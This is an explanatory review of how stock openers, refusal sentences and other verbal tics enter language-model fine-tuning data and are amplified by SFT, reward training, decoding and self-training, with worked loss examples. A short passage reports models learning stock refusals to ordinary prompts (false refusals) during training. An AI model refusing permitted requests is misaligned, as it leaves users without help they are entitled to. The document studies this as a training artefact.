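# Stock opening phrases in fine-tuning data and what language models learn from them

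## What are stock phrases in training examples, and where do they come from?

A stock phrase is wording that appears in many answers and depends little on what the user asked. Chatbots often produce phrases such as "Certainly!", "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "As an AI language model". The same phrases appear in the example answers that developers use to train chatbots, and a model trained on those examples learns the phrases along with the examples' other content. The phrases get into the examples partly because of how companies collect training data and partly because of how training works.

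A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

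To turn a base model into an assistant, developers assemble demonstrations, which pair a prompt with an answer the model should imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on these demonstrations to predict the answers token by token. Before training, software wraps each demonstration in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns start. The same marker comes directly before every answer, so if a third of the answers begin with "Sure", a third of the demonstrations train the model to predict "Sure" after that marker, whatever the prompt.

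Most assistants then go through reward-based training, also called reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers of its own instead of imitating a given one, a scoring procedure scores each answer, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a simple check, such as whether a sum is correct, or from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

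Models as well as people write demonstrations, and those written by models, called synthetic data, are common. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50,000 demonstrations from Tulu 3, a public collection. People had written 45.2% of the answers, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest.

A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right output in the training data but is not what the task is about. If every arithmetic problem in a dataset ended in a question mark and nothing else did, the question mark would be a shortcut for recognising arithmetic.

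### Five kinds of repetition

Fine-tuning data repeats itself in several ways, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The most familiar stock phrase is the opener, the first few words of an answer. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) wanted chat models to continue a piece of prose, but the models kept adding a line like "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:" before the continuation. The researchers had to remove these lines before they could study the prose.

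A refusal statement is a formulaic sentence that declines a request, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The rationale is a separate part of the refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. Refusal statements vary so little that Chang and colleagues measured refusal rates by searching answers for strings such as "I'm sorry, but". They also searched for "As an AI...", which belongs to another kind of stock phrase, the self-description, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions." Self-descriptions often accompany refusals but also appear in ordinary answers.

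Templates are fixed frames of wording, syntax or layout that are filled with varying content. A dataset may phrase every prompt for a task as "Classify the sentiment of the following review:" and change only the review. In answers, the template is often a visual layout, such as a heading, bullet points with bold labels and a closing offer of help. The training method strongly affects how often such layout appears. Chang and colleagues found that a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B trained with SFT used some markdown formatting in 48.3% of its answers, compared with 90.8% for a version trained against a reward model.

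Reasoning openers are the newest kind of stock phrase. Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and these traces tend to start the same way. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) gives "Okay, let's see," as the standard example. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) examined synthetic reasoning traces from the data used to train the open model Olmo-3-7B and found that 83% of them open with "Okay".

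### When does repetition count as a tic?

Much repetition is harmless, such as "preheat the oven" in a cookbook. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review that covers the field up to 1 October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such repetition from a verbal tic, which they define as a "recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". To identify a tic, an observer has to see a pattern recur, across comparable contexts or through one long conversation, and then judge that the context did not call for it.

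Frequency alone doesn't show that a phrase is a tic. Technical terms need repeating, an explicit transition can help a reader follow an argument, and reassurance may be the right response to someone who has just described a bereavement. Wu and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the share of answers that contain the pattern and the share in which a human rater finds at least one occurrence of it unnecessary or inappropriate. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 300 begin with "Great question!" and 250 contain "however". The first measure gives similar results for the two, 30% and 25%. If raters object to the praise in 290 answers and to "however" in 20, the second measure gives 29% and 2%, so only "Great question!" is a serious candidate for a tic. The first measure also needs a baseline of human writing with the same purpose, since encyclopedia articles and support chats follow different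 conventions.

The review sorts tics into seven categories, from favourite words to canned empathy. It groups openers with routine summaries and invitations to continue under "stock framing", and judges them by whether the frame helps the reader or recurs regardless of the task's length and content. It also recommends counting tics in reasoning traces and final answers separately, because a recurring opener in a trace is weak evidence about the answer that follows.

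Nobody can say with much confidence how bad the newest models are by these standards. Wu and colleagues catalogued thirteen current models from eight developers and found few comparable measurements of them. The research papers they draw on mostly tested earlier generations, so for current releases they relied largely on developers' release notes and on 28 forum posts and personal reviews. Many of the posts and reviews lacked the full prompts and outputs, and some praised the new models for writing more clearly. Even a careful count can quickly become outdated. On 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services with a version that repeated itself less, and kept the name, though the repetition it had measured was of identical software commands, not phrases. The review collected no new model answers, and the two measures it proposes have not yet been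 tested in a large trial.

### How the phrases get into the data

People put some stock phrases in training examples on purpose. Companies give written guidelines to the annotators who write or grade demonstrations, and a phrase recommended in the guidelines will appear in many of those demonstrations. System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, can contain similar advice. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model of the same name, lists several system prompts, including one that tells the assistant to mark uncertainty with "phrases such as 'I'm not sure' or 'I think'". If a model answers ten thousand questions under an instruction like that, and a developer then uses the answers as demonstrations without the instruction, the data will include the phrases but not the reason for them.

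Attempts to remove one stock phrase can introduce another. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, reproduces a passage with good and bad answers to a user who asks whether to buy a certain stock. The bad answer opens with a disclaimer that the assistant is not a licensed financial advisor. The good one opens "I can't give direct financial advice, but I can help". This is friendlier, but an annotator could just as easily use the same frame ("I can't do this, but I can do that") for questions about medicine or law.

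Refusals are the extreme case of stock phrasing. A developer who has collected several thousand harmful prompts needs a refusal for each. The requests differ, but the desired behaviour is the same every time, and reusing a sentence that the company's reviewers have already approved carries little risk. The easiest solution is to write one refusal, or a handful, and reuse it for all the prompts, so that thousands of different prompts have practically the same answer.

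The teacher model is a larger and less deliberate source. Training a student model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and it is routine. For example, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 was trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a single teacher writes most of the answers, most of the text the student learns to imitate has that teacher's mannerisms.

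A student model can retain its teacher's sentence patterns through a good deal of later training, and researchers can detect them. The method of Jang and colleagues replaces every word of an answer with its part of speech, counts runs of three to five tags, and averages the counts into a profile for each candidate teacher. It drops the runs that all candidates use at similar rates, then checks which profile is unusually close to the student's answers. They tested it on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Ten of the twelve had since been trained further by reward or self-play, with no new R1 answers. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both mathematical and conversational prompts, but not of the two base models from which they all descended.

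Sentence structure survives in these tests, but that doesn't establish whether a particular phrase such as "Certainly!" lasts as long. Words also help identify the teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) compared part-of-speech patterns with word sequences directly. On a set of common-sense questions, part-of-speech patterns identified the teacher with 67% accuracy, against 48% for word sequences. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, word sequences did slightly better, with 52% against 48%.

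Teachers may also explain why models from rival companies sound alike. Milička and colleagues took 500 samples of British English from a corpus that predates ChatGPT and asked thirteen models, the latest of them GPT-4.5 from early 2025, to continue the first 500 words of each in the same style. They then compared the continuations with the rest of each human text. "Testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in the machine-written continuations and 7 times per million in the human corpus. The longer phrase "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million in the machine text and never in the human text.

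Models trained with instruction tuning (SFT and related methods) produced nearly all of these. The phrase was rare or absent in base models, so web text alone is probably not the source. It also appeared in tuned models from several companies. Milička and colleagues consider it plausible that this happens because developers tune their models on synthetic data from other models, and that data contains the same stock phrases.

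Models could plausibly have picked up these phrases by training on one another's output, but we can't tell from the counts alone because the companies do not disclose their tuning data. Training on human preferences could also explain the overlap. Juzek and Ward, in a 2024 study summarised by Wu and colleagues, looked at 21 words that chatbots overuse in scientific abstracts, and their comparisons between models suggested that preference training probably contributes. If raters at different companies reward the same slightly grand style, their models could converge on "testament to" without training on one another's output. Both explanations may well be correct.

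### The goblins

The remaining route is the reuse of a model's own output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) documents one case in unusual detail, explaining why several generations of the company's models kept mentioning goblins.

The habit began with GPT-5.1. After its launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

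Mentions of the creatures returned with GPT-5.4, more often than before, and this time the analysts found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for playful language and a light treatment of serious subjects. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it used the word nearly eighty times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

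A playful prompt could explain some of that, but not why the numbers grew from one release to the next, so OpenAI looked at the reward-based training. Analysts took answers that the model had written during training and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The signal was supposed to favour a playful style, and creature metaphors evidently counted as playful.

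That still left the goblins in conversations where no one had chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training, with the Nerdy prompt and without it, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread beyond it. The company describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
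3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers take answers of this kind as demonstrations for SFT.
5. SFT makes the word more probable still.

A search of the SFT data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Others contained raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the company classed as related tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

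OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. That model never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. When staff noticed this in Codex, the company's coding agent, they added an instruction to its prompt. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice and barred mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

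The evidence is stronger for some steps of this story than for others. The company measured the reward signal's preference and the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt. For SFT, the evidence is a search that found "many" examples, with no count and no comparison between a model trained on them and one trained without them. GPT-5.5 would be the natural test, but its training started before the company identified the faulty reward, so its goblins could have come from the demonstrations, the reward or both. Most of the published figures are also relative, so a rise of 175% doesn't show how many answers contained a goblin to begin with.

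The case concerns a word, which can appear anywhere in an answer. The best evidence on openers in reward-based training comes from a much smaller experiment.

### Openers that no demonstration taught

Chang and colleagues tested whether a very crude reward could train an assistant. They used BLEU, an old measure from machine translation. It counts how many runs of one to four words an answer shares with a reference answer, and it penalizes answers that are too short. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, BLEU scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with an ordinary reward model, and others with SFT on the same 5,000 prompts.

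BLEU, a crude reward, worked about as well as the reward model on standard tests. As a side effect, 51.6% of answers from Qwen2.5-3B trained with BLEU began with "Certainly!", as did 27.1% of those from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. With the reward model, the most common opener was "Sure!", at 70.6% for the 3B model and 35.2% for the 7B model. Both openers were rare in the Qwen base models. After SFT, roughly 20 to 25% of answers began with "To...", as in "To address your query", but the base models did much the same, so SFT probably did not teach them that.

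The BLEU reward is unlikely to be the source of "Certainly!", since fewer than 1% of the reference answers contained the phrase and BLEU gives an answer no credit for words that its reference lacks. Chang and colleagues think that the training amplified a faint bias from Qwen's original training data, too weak to show in what the base model normally writes. That seems the most likely explanation for "Certainly!". The case for the same explanation of "Sure!" is weaker, because a reward model might simply give higher scores to answers that start that way, and a low count in the references would not rule that out.

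Both openers stayed rare in every version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but its training differed from that of the Qwen models. The base model was too weak at following instructions to start from, so the researchers first gave it a round of SFT on the full 50,000 demonstrations, which the Qwen models skipped. Those demonstrations may have settled how Llama begins its answers before any reward was applied, so the result doesn't establish that Llama's original training lacked the bias. The Qwen results still show that a developer can find "Certainly!" at the start of half a model's answers when hardly any of the training answers contained it. If the developer then collects those answers as demonstrations for the next model, the opener enters that model's training data.

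### A model's own text, generation after generation

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) ran that loop for eleven generations with no reward and no added human text. Liu had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write 3,000 short texts, fine-tuned the model on them, had the new version write another 3,000, and repeated the process. Liu measured seventeen features of the language, chosen in advance.

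Surface markers became more common, with connectives such as "however" and "moreover" rising by 126%, hedges such as "perhaps" by 44%, and dashes by 29%. More demanding constructions became rarer. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Common measures of complexity improved despite this loss, because words got longer and vocabulary more varied.

Liu attributes the pattern to structural depth, his term for the number of nested grammatical dependencies a feature requires. "However" requires none and can start almost any sentence, while a passive needs an auxiliary verb and rearranged participants. If the model completes each step with probability *p*, a structure that needs *d* steps appears with probability of roughly *p* to the power *d*. Each generation then trains on text in which the deeper structures are already a little too rare, and the shortfall compounds.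 Across five models, depth predicted which features declined (a rank correlation of 0.54) much better than the features' initial frequency did. When Liu fine-tuned on human text instead, the correlation disappeared.

Exclamation marks are an exception to this pattern, because they are a very shallow feature and yet fell by 99%. Liu attributes the fall to their low starting rate, about 1.0 per thousand tokens in GPT-2's sampled text, which was too low for the self-training loop to reinforce them. But connectives started at 1.6, not much higher, and the threshold between the two seems to have been fitted afterwards. The exception complicates any account of "Certainly!" and "Sure!", since it means that self-training alone does not favour every shallow marker that seems common.

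The decline of complex syntax is also clearest in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B, one of the four other models, passives fell by half but question marks rose by 44%. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest, the shallowest features more than quadrupled on average, while the two deepest groups hardly changed (−3% and +4%). All five are small, old base models that wrote free text rather than replies to a user. Developers who reuse model output also normally select it and mix it with other data. Still, shallow features, which a writer can add to a sentence on any subject, grew fastest on average in all five models.

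## How does fine-tuning turn a repeated phrase into a habit?

Supervised fine-tuning treats "Certainly!" the same way it treats the rest of an answer. Each token in a demonstration adds one term to a number called the loss, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. A phrase that opens thousands of answers adds thousands of nearly identical terms, so a single change to the model can reduce them all.

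### The loss and a worked example

For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the answer. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

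Suppose that 60% of the answers in a dataset open with "Certainly!" and that eight other openers account for 5% each. For simplicity, treat each opener as one token, and assume that the prompt gives no clue as to which opener follows. If the model gives "Certainly!" a probability of q and divides the rest equally among the other eight, the average loss on the opening token is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log((1 − q)/8)

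The average loss is smallest, at 1.50, when q, the probability the model gives to "Certainly!", is 0.6. At q = 0.9 it rises to 1.82, because the 40% of answers that begin differently now add far more to it. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces the proportions in the data rather than exaggerating the phrase, and it gives "Certainly!" a probability of 0.6 whatever the user asks.

The model also picks up the phrase early. Training changes the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the push on a demonstrated token's score grows as the model's probability for that token falls. Averaged over the dataset, the upward push on an opener equals its share of the data minus its current probability. If all nine openers start at 1%, the push on "Certainly!" is 0.59, nearly fifteen times the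 0.04 on each of the others. The push on "Certainly!" shrinks as the model learns, and disappears when the phrase's probability reaches 0.6, its share of the data.

Fine-tuning reinforces most content words less consistently than a stock opening. A demonstration about the capital of Australia makes "Canberra" more likely after that question, but the next demonstration calls for a different word in a different context. In contrast, sixty of every hundred demonstrations make "Certainly!" more likely directly after the same chat-template marker, so their effects accumulate. How much the model has to change depends on how likely it was to use the phrase before fine-tuning. According to a rival account, fine-tuning mostly elicits habits that the base model already had.

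### What decoding adds

How often a model writes "Certainly!" depends partly on decoding, the step in which software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a model that gives "Certainly!" a probability of 0.6 opens every answer with it. The other eight openers, which made up 40% of the data, never appear.

The usual alternative is to sample at random from probabilities that a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, the exponent is about 1.43, which turns the 0.6 for "Certainly!" into 0.482 and the 0.05 for each of the eight other openings into 0.0138. After rescaling, the probability of "Certainly!" is 0.482 / (0.482 + 8 × 0.0138), or about 81%. The output matches the 60% in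 the training data only at T = 1.

Decoding can therefore account for a good part of what looks like a trained habit, and a count of openers is hard to interpret without the decoding settings. The difference becomes permanent if a developer reuses the output as demonstrations. A second model trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 learns to use the phrase 81% of the time, and sampling from that model at the same temperature raises the proportion to about 95%. Another round raises it above 99%, although no reward favoured the phrase.

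### How training on one prompt affects another

The example assumed that the prompt makes no difference. In reality, training on one prompt affects some prompts more than others, and Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this effect down into factors. Suppose the model makes one small update on prompt x with answer y, and x′ is some other prompt. For a model that makes a single prediction per input, the change is approximately

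Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

- **η** is the learning rate, which scales every update.
- **G** is the error term: the model's current probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other. It sets the direction of the update and shrinks as the model learns the demonstration.
- **K** is the similarity kernel. It compares how the model's scores for the two prompts depend on its internal parameters. If the same parameters matter for both, K is large and the update carries over from x to x′.
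- **A** adjusts the result to the model's current probabilities for x′, which must still add up to 1.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to label a 9 as a "4", because the two digits look alike. The update hardly affected the prediction for a 0.

In a language model, the equation applies most directly to the first token of an answer. The context is then just the prompt, so choosing an opener is a single prediction, much like labelling a digit. Each later token also depends on the answer so far, so K has to compare partial answers as well as prompts, and the full equation adds up the effects of every token in the demonstration. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the first token partly for this reason. In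 its study of false refusals, the probability of a stock refusal to ordinary prompts reached about 10% during training.

Any two prompts in the same chat template also end with the same marker, which probably makes K larger at the first position than their subjects would suggest. This is an inference from the equation, not a measurement.

### Answers to other questions

Ren and Sutherland tested their analysis on models with between 0.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 demonstrations at a time from two public datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the probability the model assigned to various answers during training. The probability of the demonstrated answer rose steadily. The probabilities of rephrased versions of it and of good answers from outside the training set rose at first and then fell. The probability of randomly scrambled words fell from the start.

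The probability of answers to other questions in the training set kept rising throughout training, even after an unrelated prompt. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that the model also trains on those answers after their own prompts, and part of each update carries over to other prompts. An answer from outside the training set gets only a smaller increase, through its resemblance to the demonstrations. As the error term shrinks, that increase fades, and the growing probability of the demonstrated answer reduces the probability of the outside answer.

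They offer this as a "hypothetical explanation" of why a fine-tuned model might answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. The caution is justified because they measured the probability of whole answers, and even the correct answers had an average log-probability of only about −90 after eight epochs (passes through the data). The model would practically never write out a mismatched answer in full. The experiment also doesn't show which words were responsible for the rise. Phrases that many answers share are the obvious candidates, since every demonstration that contains them makes them more probable.

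Ren and Sutherland also found that answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another during training, however different their meaning. This may help explain why a student model picks up its teacher's mannerisms. They suspect that the answers influence one another because they share ChatGPT's favourite idioms, but they left the question for later work.

Preference training can strengthen a habit more than SFT would. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common next stage, trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. Lowering the worse answer's probability has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call squeezing, in which most of the lost probability goes to the token that was already most likely.

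In the fitted model of the nine openers, one small step on the scores to penalize a single 5% opener makes that opener and the seven other rare ones less likely, and "Certainly!" gains all the probability they lose. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, nearly all the answers they tracked became less probable, while the average log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. They suggest that this effect may explain why some models repeat themselves after preference training. It would also let a phrase become more probable than its share of the data, even before decoding has any effect.

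### Separating boilerplate from reasoning

If stock phrases take up too much of a model's training, giving them less weight should improve the rest of its answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, using agent data, where a model has to plan steps and call software tools. Many of the answers have fields labelled "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input", and the thoughts contain many connecting phrases such as "Based on the user's request" and "By doing so".

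A boilerplate token is one that a model can predict without knowing which prompt the answer belongs to. Ye and colleagues find such tokens by deliberately mixing up the data:

1. They take 1% of the dataset and shuffle the answers, so that a question about smartphones might come with an answer about the weather.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs. The prompts are now useless as a guide, so the copy mainly learns what the answers have in common.
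3. They return to the correctly matched data and compare each token's loss under the copy with its loss under the original model.

They classify a token as boilerplate if its loss went down or stayed the same, and as a reasoning token if its loss went up. In one example, the method split the function name "smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2", marking "smart_phones" as reasoning and the rest as boilerplate, perhaps because many function names end in a similar way. When the same name reappeared in the "Action" field, the method marked all of it as boilerplate, since the model could copy it from the thought above.

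The rule would work well for "Certainly!". If the original model gave it a probability of 1%, and the copy learned the true 60%, its loss would fall from 4.6 to 0.5. Rarer variants are harder to catch. If the original model gave an opener a probability of 10%, and the copy learned that it appears in only 5% of the answers, its loss would rise from 2.3 to 3.0. The rule would then label the opener as reasoning, though it depends on the prompt no more than "Certainly!" does. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail where boilerplate is varied.

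They could check only some of the labels. For format tokens, such as brackets and field names, the error rate was 0.82% on one dataset and 2.62% on the other. They did not check the labels on the connecting phrases because they thought even experts would struggle to label them consistently. "Based on", for example, could belong to either the reasoning or the template.

During ordinary SFT, reasoning tokens had a higher loss than boilerplate. Ye and colleagues also plotted the two losses separately for test questions that the model got wrong, and they interpreted the curves as a sign that it had overfitted the boilerplate. The average loss can hide this. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports a similar effect in reasoning traces. Routine tokens, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5", made the average loss lower on traces from DeepSeek-R1 than on traces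 from gpt-oss-120b, but the losses on key reasoning tokens were close.

To shift the emphasis, Ye and colleagues calculate a separate loss for each group, L_b for boilerplate and L_r for reasoning, and combine them:

L = w_b L_b + w_r L_r, where w_r = exp(L_r/τ) / (exp(L_b/τ) + exp(L_r/τ)) and w_b = 1 − w_r

The group with the higher loss gets more weight, and the constant τ controls how much more. With τ = 1 and losses of 1.0 for reasoning and 0.2 for boilerplate, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. As the gap between the losses closes, both weights approach 0.5. Training with these weights brought the loss on reasoning tokens well below its level under ordinary SFT. The loss on boilerplate stayed about the same, so the model could evidently learn the format with less emphasis on it.

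Ye and colleagues trained two Llama models this way on about 28,000 agent examples and 93,000 general conversations, and tested them on four agent benchmarks. They also tried replacing the adaptive weights with fixed ones, and the shuffle method with regular expressions (handwritten search patterns). The table gives the average scores.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
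| Ordinary SFT | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Shuffle method, adaptive weights | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| Shuffle method, fixed weights | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| Regular expressions, adaptive weights | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Regular expressions, fixed weights | 44.5 | 49.3 |

Reweighting did worse than no reweighting when it relied on regular expressions to identify boilerplate. Regular expressions can find "Action:" and brackets, but connecting phrases vary too much for them to catch. These phrases therefore stayed in the same group as the reasoning tokens and probably gained weight along with them. A developer who filters out only the easy boilerplate may end up giving more weight to the boilerplate that remains.

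Much of the improvement comes from the Nexus benchmark, which the training data did not cover. Scores there rose from 14.0 to 27.8 for the first model and from 19.5 to 32.0 for the second, about half and two-thirds of the total gain, respectively. The instruction in the Nexus prompt is to return only a function call. In all three examples that Ye and colleagues print, the ordinary SFT model added a label and a paragraph of explanation. In one of them, both models wrote the same call and differed only in the extra text. So some of the gain may come from breaking a habit rather than from better reasoning. Three chosen examples can't settle how much, but they do show a model keeping to a template despite an explicit instruction.

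All this evidence comes from agent data with rigid formats, where the same fields and transitions recur in thousands of answers. Ye and colleagues did not apply the method to the general conversations in their training mix. Whether it would help with "Certainly!" in ordinary chat is still unknown.

### Which tokens should count for more?

Much of the later work drops the two groups and gives every token its own weight:

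L = −Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Ordinary SFT gives every token a weight of 1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that equal weights can suppress valid alternatives and make a model's output less diverse. Methods that change the weights differ in which tokens they favour. Ye and colleagues give more weight to the group with the higher loss. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) instead sets each token's weight to its current probability, so the model learns most from tokens to which it already assigns a high probability. *PriFT* (2026) lists two other methods, TALR and ProFit, that also favour such tokens.

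The case for this is that an unlikely token is not always worth learning. Li and colleagues note that it may carry new information, but it may also be an error or one of several equally good ways to say something. Ordinary SFT makes a large update toward the token in all of these cases. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that probability or loss alone is not enough to reliably distinguish a difficult reasoning step from noise. The shuffle method has some advantage here, because it also tests whether a token depends on the prompt.

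DFT could make the stock-phrase problem worse. Multiplying each token's update by its probability has the same effect as training the model to maximize plain probability instead of log-probability. In the example with nine openers, if the model gives "Certainly!" a probability of q, the average probability of the demonstrated opener is 0.6q + 0.05(1 − q). This increases with q, so the best model under DFT gives "Certainly!" a probability of 1, where ordinary SFT would stop at 0.6. This calculation uses a toy dataset, but *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a general tendency for DFT to concentrate a model more and more on its likeliest outputs. The paper adds that researchers still don't fully understand why token weighting helps.

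*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) proposes a compromise called TrimSFT, which reduces the weight of tokens to which the model already assigns very high or very low probability. A stock opener would probably have less influence on training once the model had learned it, but TrimSFT would not undo that learning.

Li and colleagues address that limitation. A weight of zero or more can strengthen or weaken the push towards a demonstrated token, but it cannot reverse it. Their method, SCALE, starts with ordinary SFT and freezes the resulting changes to the model. It then learns how strongly to apply those changes at each token, and can also apply them in reverse. On mathematics tests, three models trained this way scored 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than when trained with DFT.

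These tests measured correct answers, not repeated phrases. SCALE might not help with openers, because it adjusts the changes to make the model more certain of the next token. With the nine openers, the easiest way to do that is to make "Certainly!" even more likely.

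## How much does the opening phrase steer the rest of the answer?

A language model cannot go back to change its opener. Once it has written "Certainly!", every later choice depends on that word as well as on the prompt. For an opener F and a continuation z, the probability of the whole answer to a prompt x is

p(F, z | x) = p(F | x) · p(z | x, F)

Training that makes an opener more common raises the first factor. The second factor is the opener's effect on the rest of the answer. A few words can have a large effect because they often indicate what kind of text will follow. On the web, "Once upon a time" usually comes before a children's story, and "Dear Sir or Madam" before a formal letter. If "Certainly!" mostly comes before tidy, helpful answers, a model that has just written it will probably continue in that style.

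### Counting the plausible next tokens

The branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens, and researchers use it to measure how far training narrows a model's choices. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. At position t in an answer, the entropy is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v, given the prompt and the answer so far. For answers of N tokens, the branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

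B = exp((H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N)

Here each entropy is an average over the answers the model might write.

If a model has four equally likely options at every step, B is 4. B is lower if the options are not equally likely. In the earlier example, "Certainly!" had a probability of 60% and eight other openers had 5% each. The entropy of that choice is 1.50, and its exponential is 4.5, so the nine openers are equivalent to about four and a half equally likely ones. If nine more tokens follow, each with an entropy of only 0.1, the average entropy for the ten-token answer is 0.24 and B falls to 1.27. B can therefore be low for a whole answer even when the model has a wide choice at the start.

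Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base models with aligned versions of the same models, which had gone through SFT and preference training. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories, writing that had to avoid certain words, and continuing strings of random tokens.

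The aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower overall than the base models. At the start of answers, the gap was as large as tenfold, with about 12 for base models and 1.2 for aligned ones. Because branching factors multiply with each token, a factor of 12 gives about 250,000 plausible sequences over five tokens, compared with about two and a half for a factor of 1.2.

The aligned models received their prompts in a chat template, so some of the gap at the start may come from the format. The researchers also counted only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to cover 90% of the probability. If a model gives "Certainly!" a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly among eight other openers, its true branching factor at that point is 1.7, but the cut-off reduces it to 1. The cut-off affects base models too, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the values.

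Either SFT or preference training can cause the larger drop in branching factor. When OLMo 2 models wrote stories, SFT reduced the 7B model's branching factor by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even in base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. So the narrowing happens with or without a stock opening phrase, but alignment training makes the range of choices much smaller from the first few words.

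### Giving a base model the right words

Yang, Li and Holtzman suspected that alignment training mainly steers a model towards words such as "Sure", and that the base model already continues from them predictably. They tested this with a method called nudging, in which the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a smaller chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied one word before the base model continued.

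On a set of general instructions, most of the nudges came early, and the branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) dropped quickly. It dropped more slowly on exam questions. The large model's parameters were unchanged, so it must already have been able to produce the predictable continuations. This supports the view that fine-tuning partly draws out behavior the model already had.

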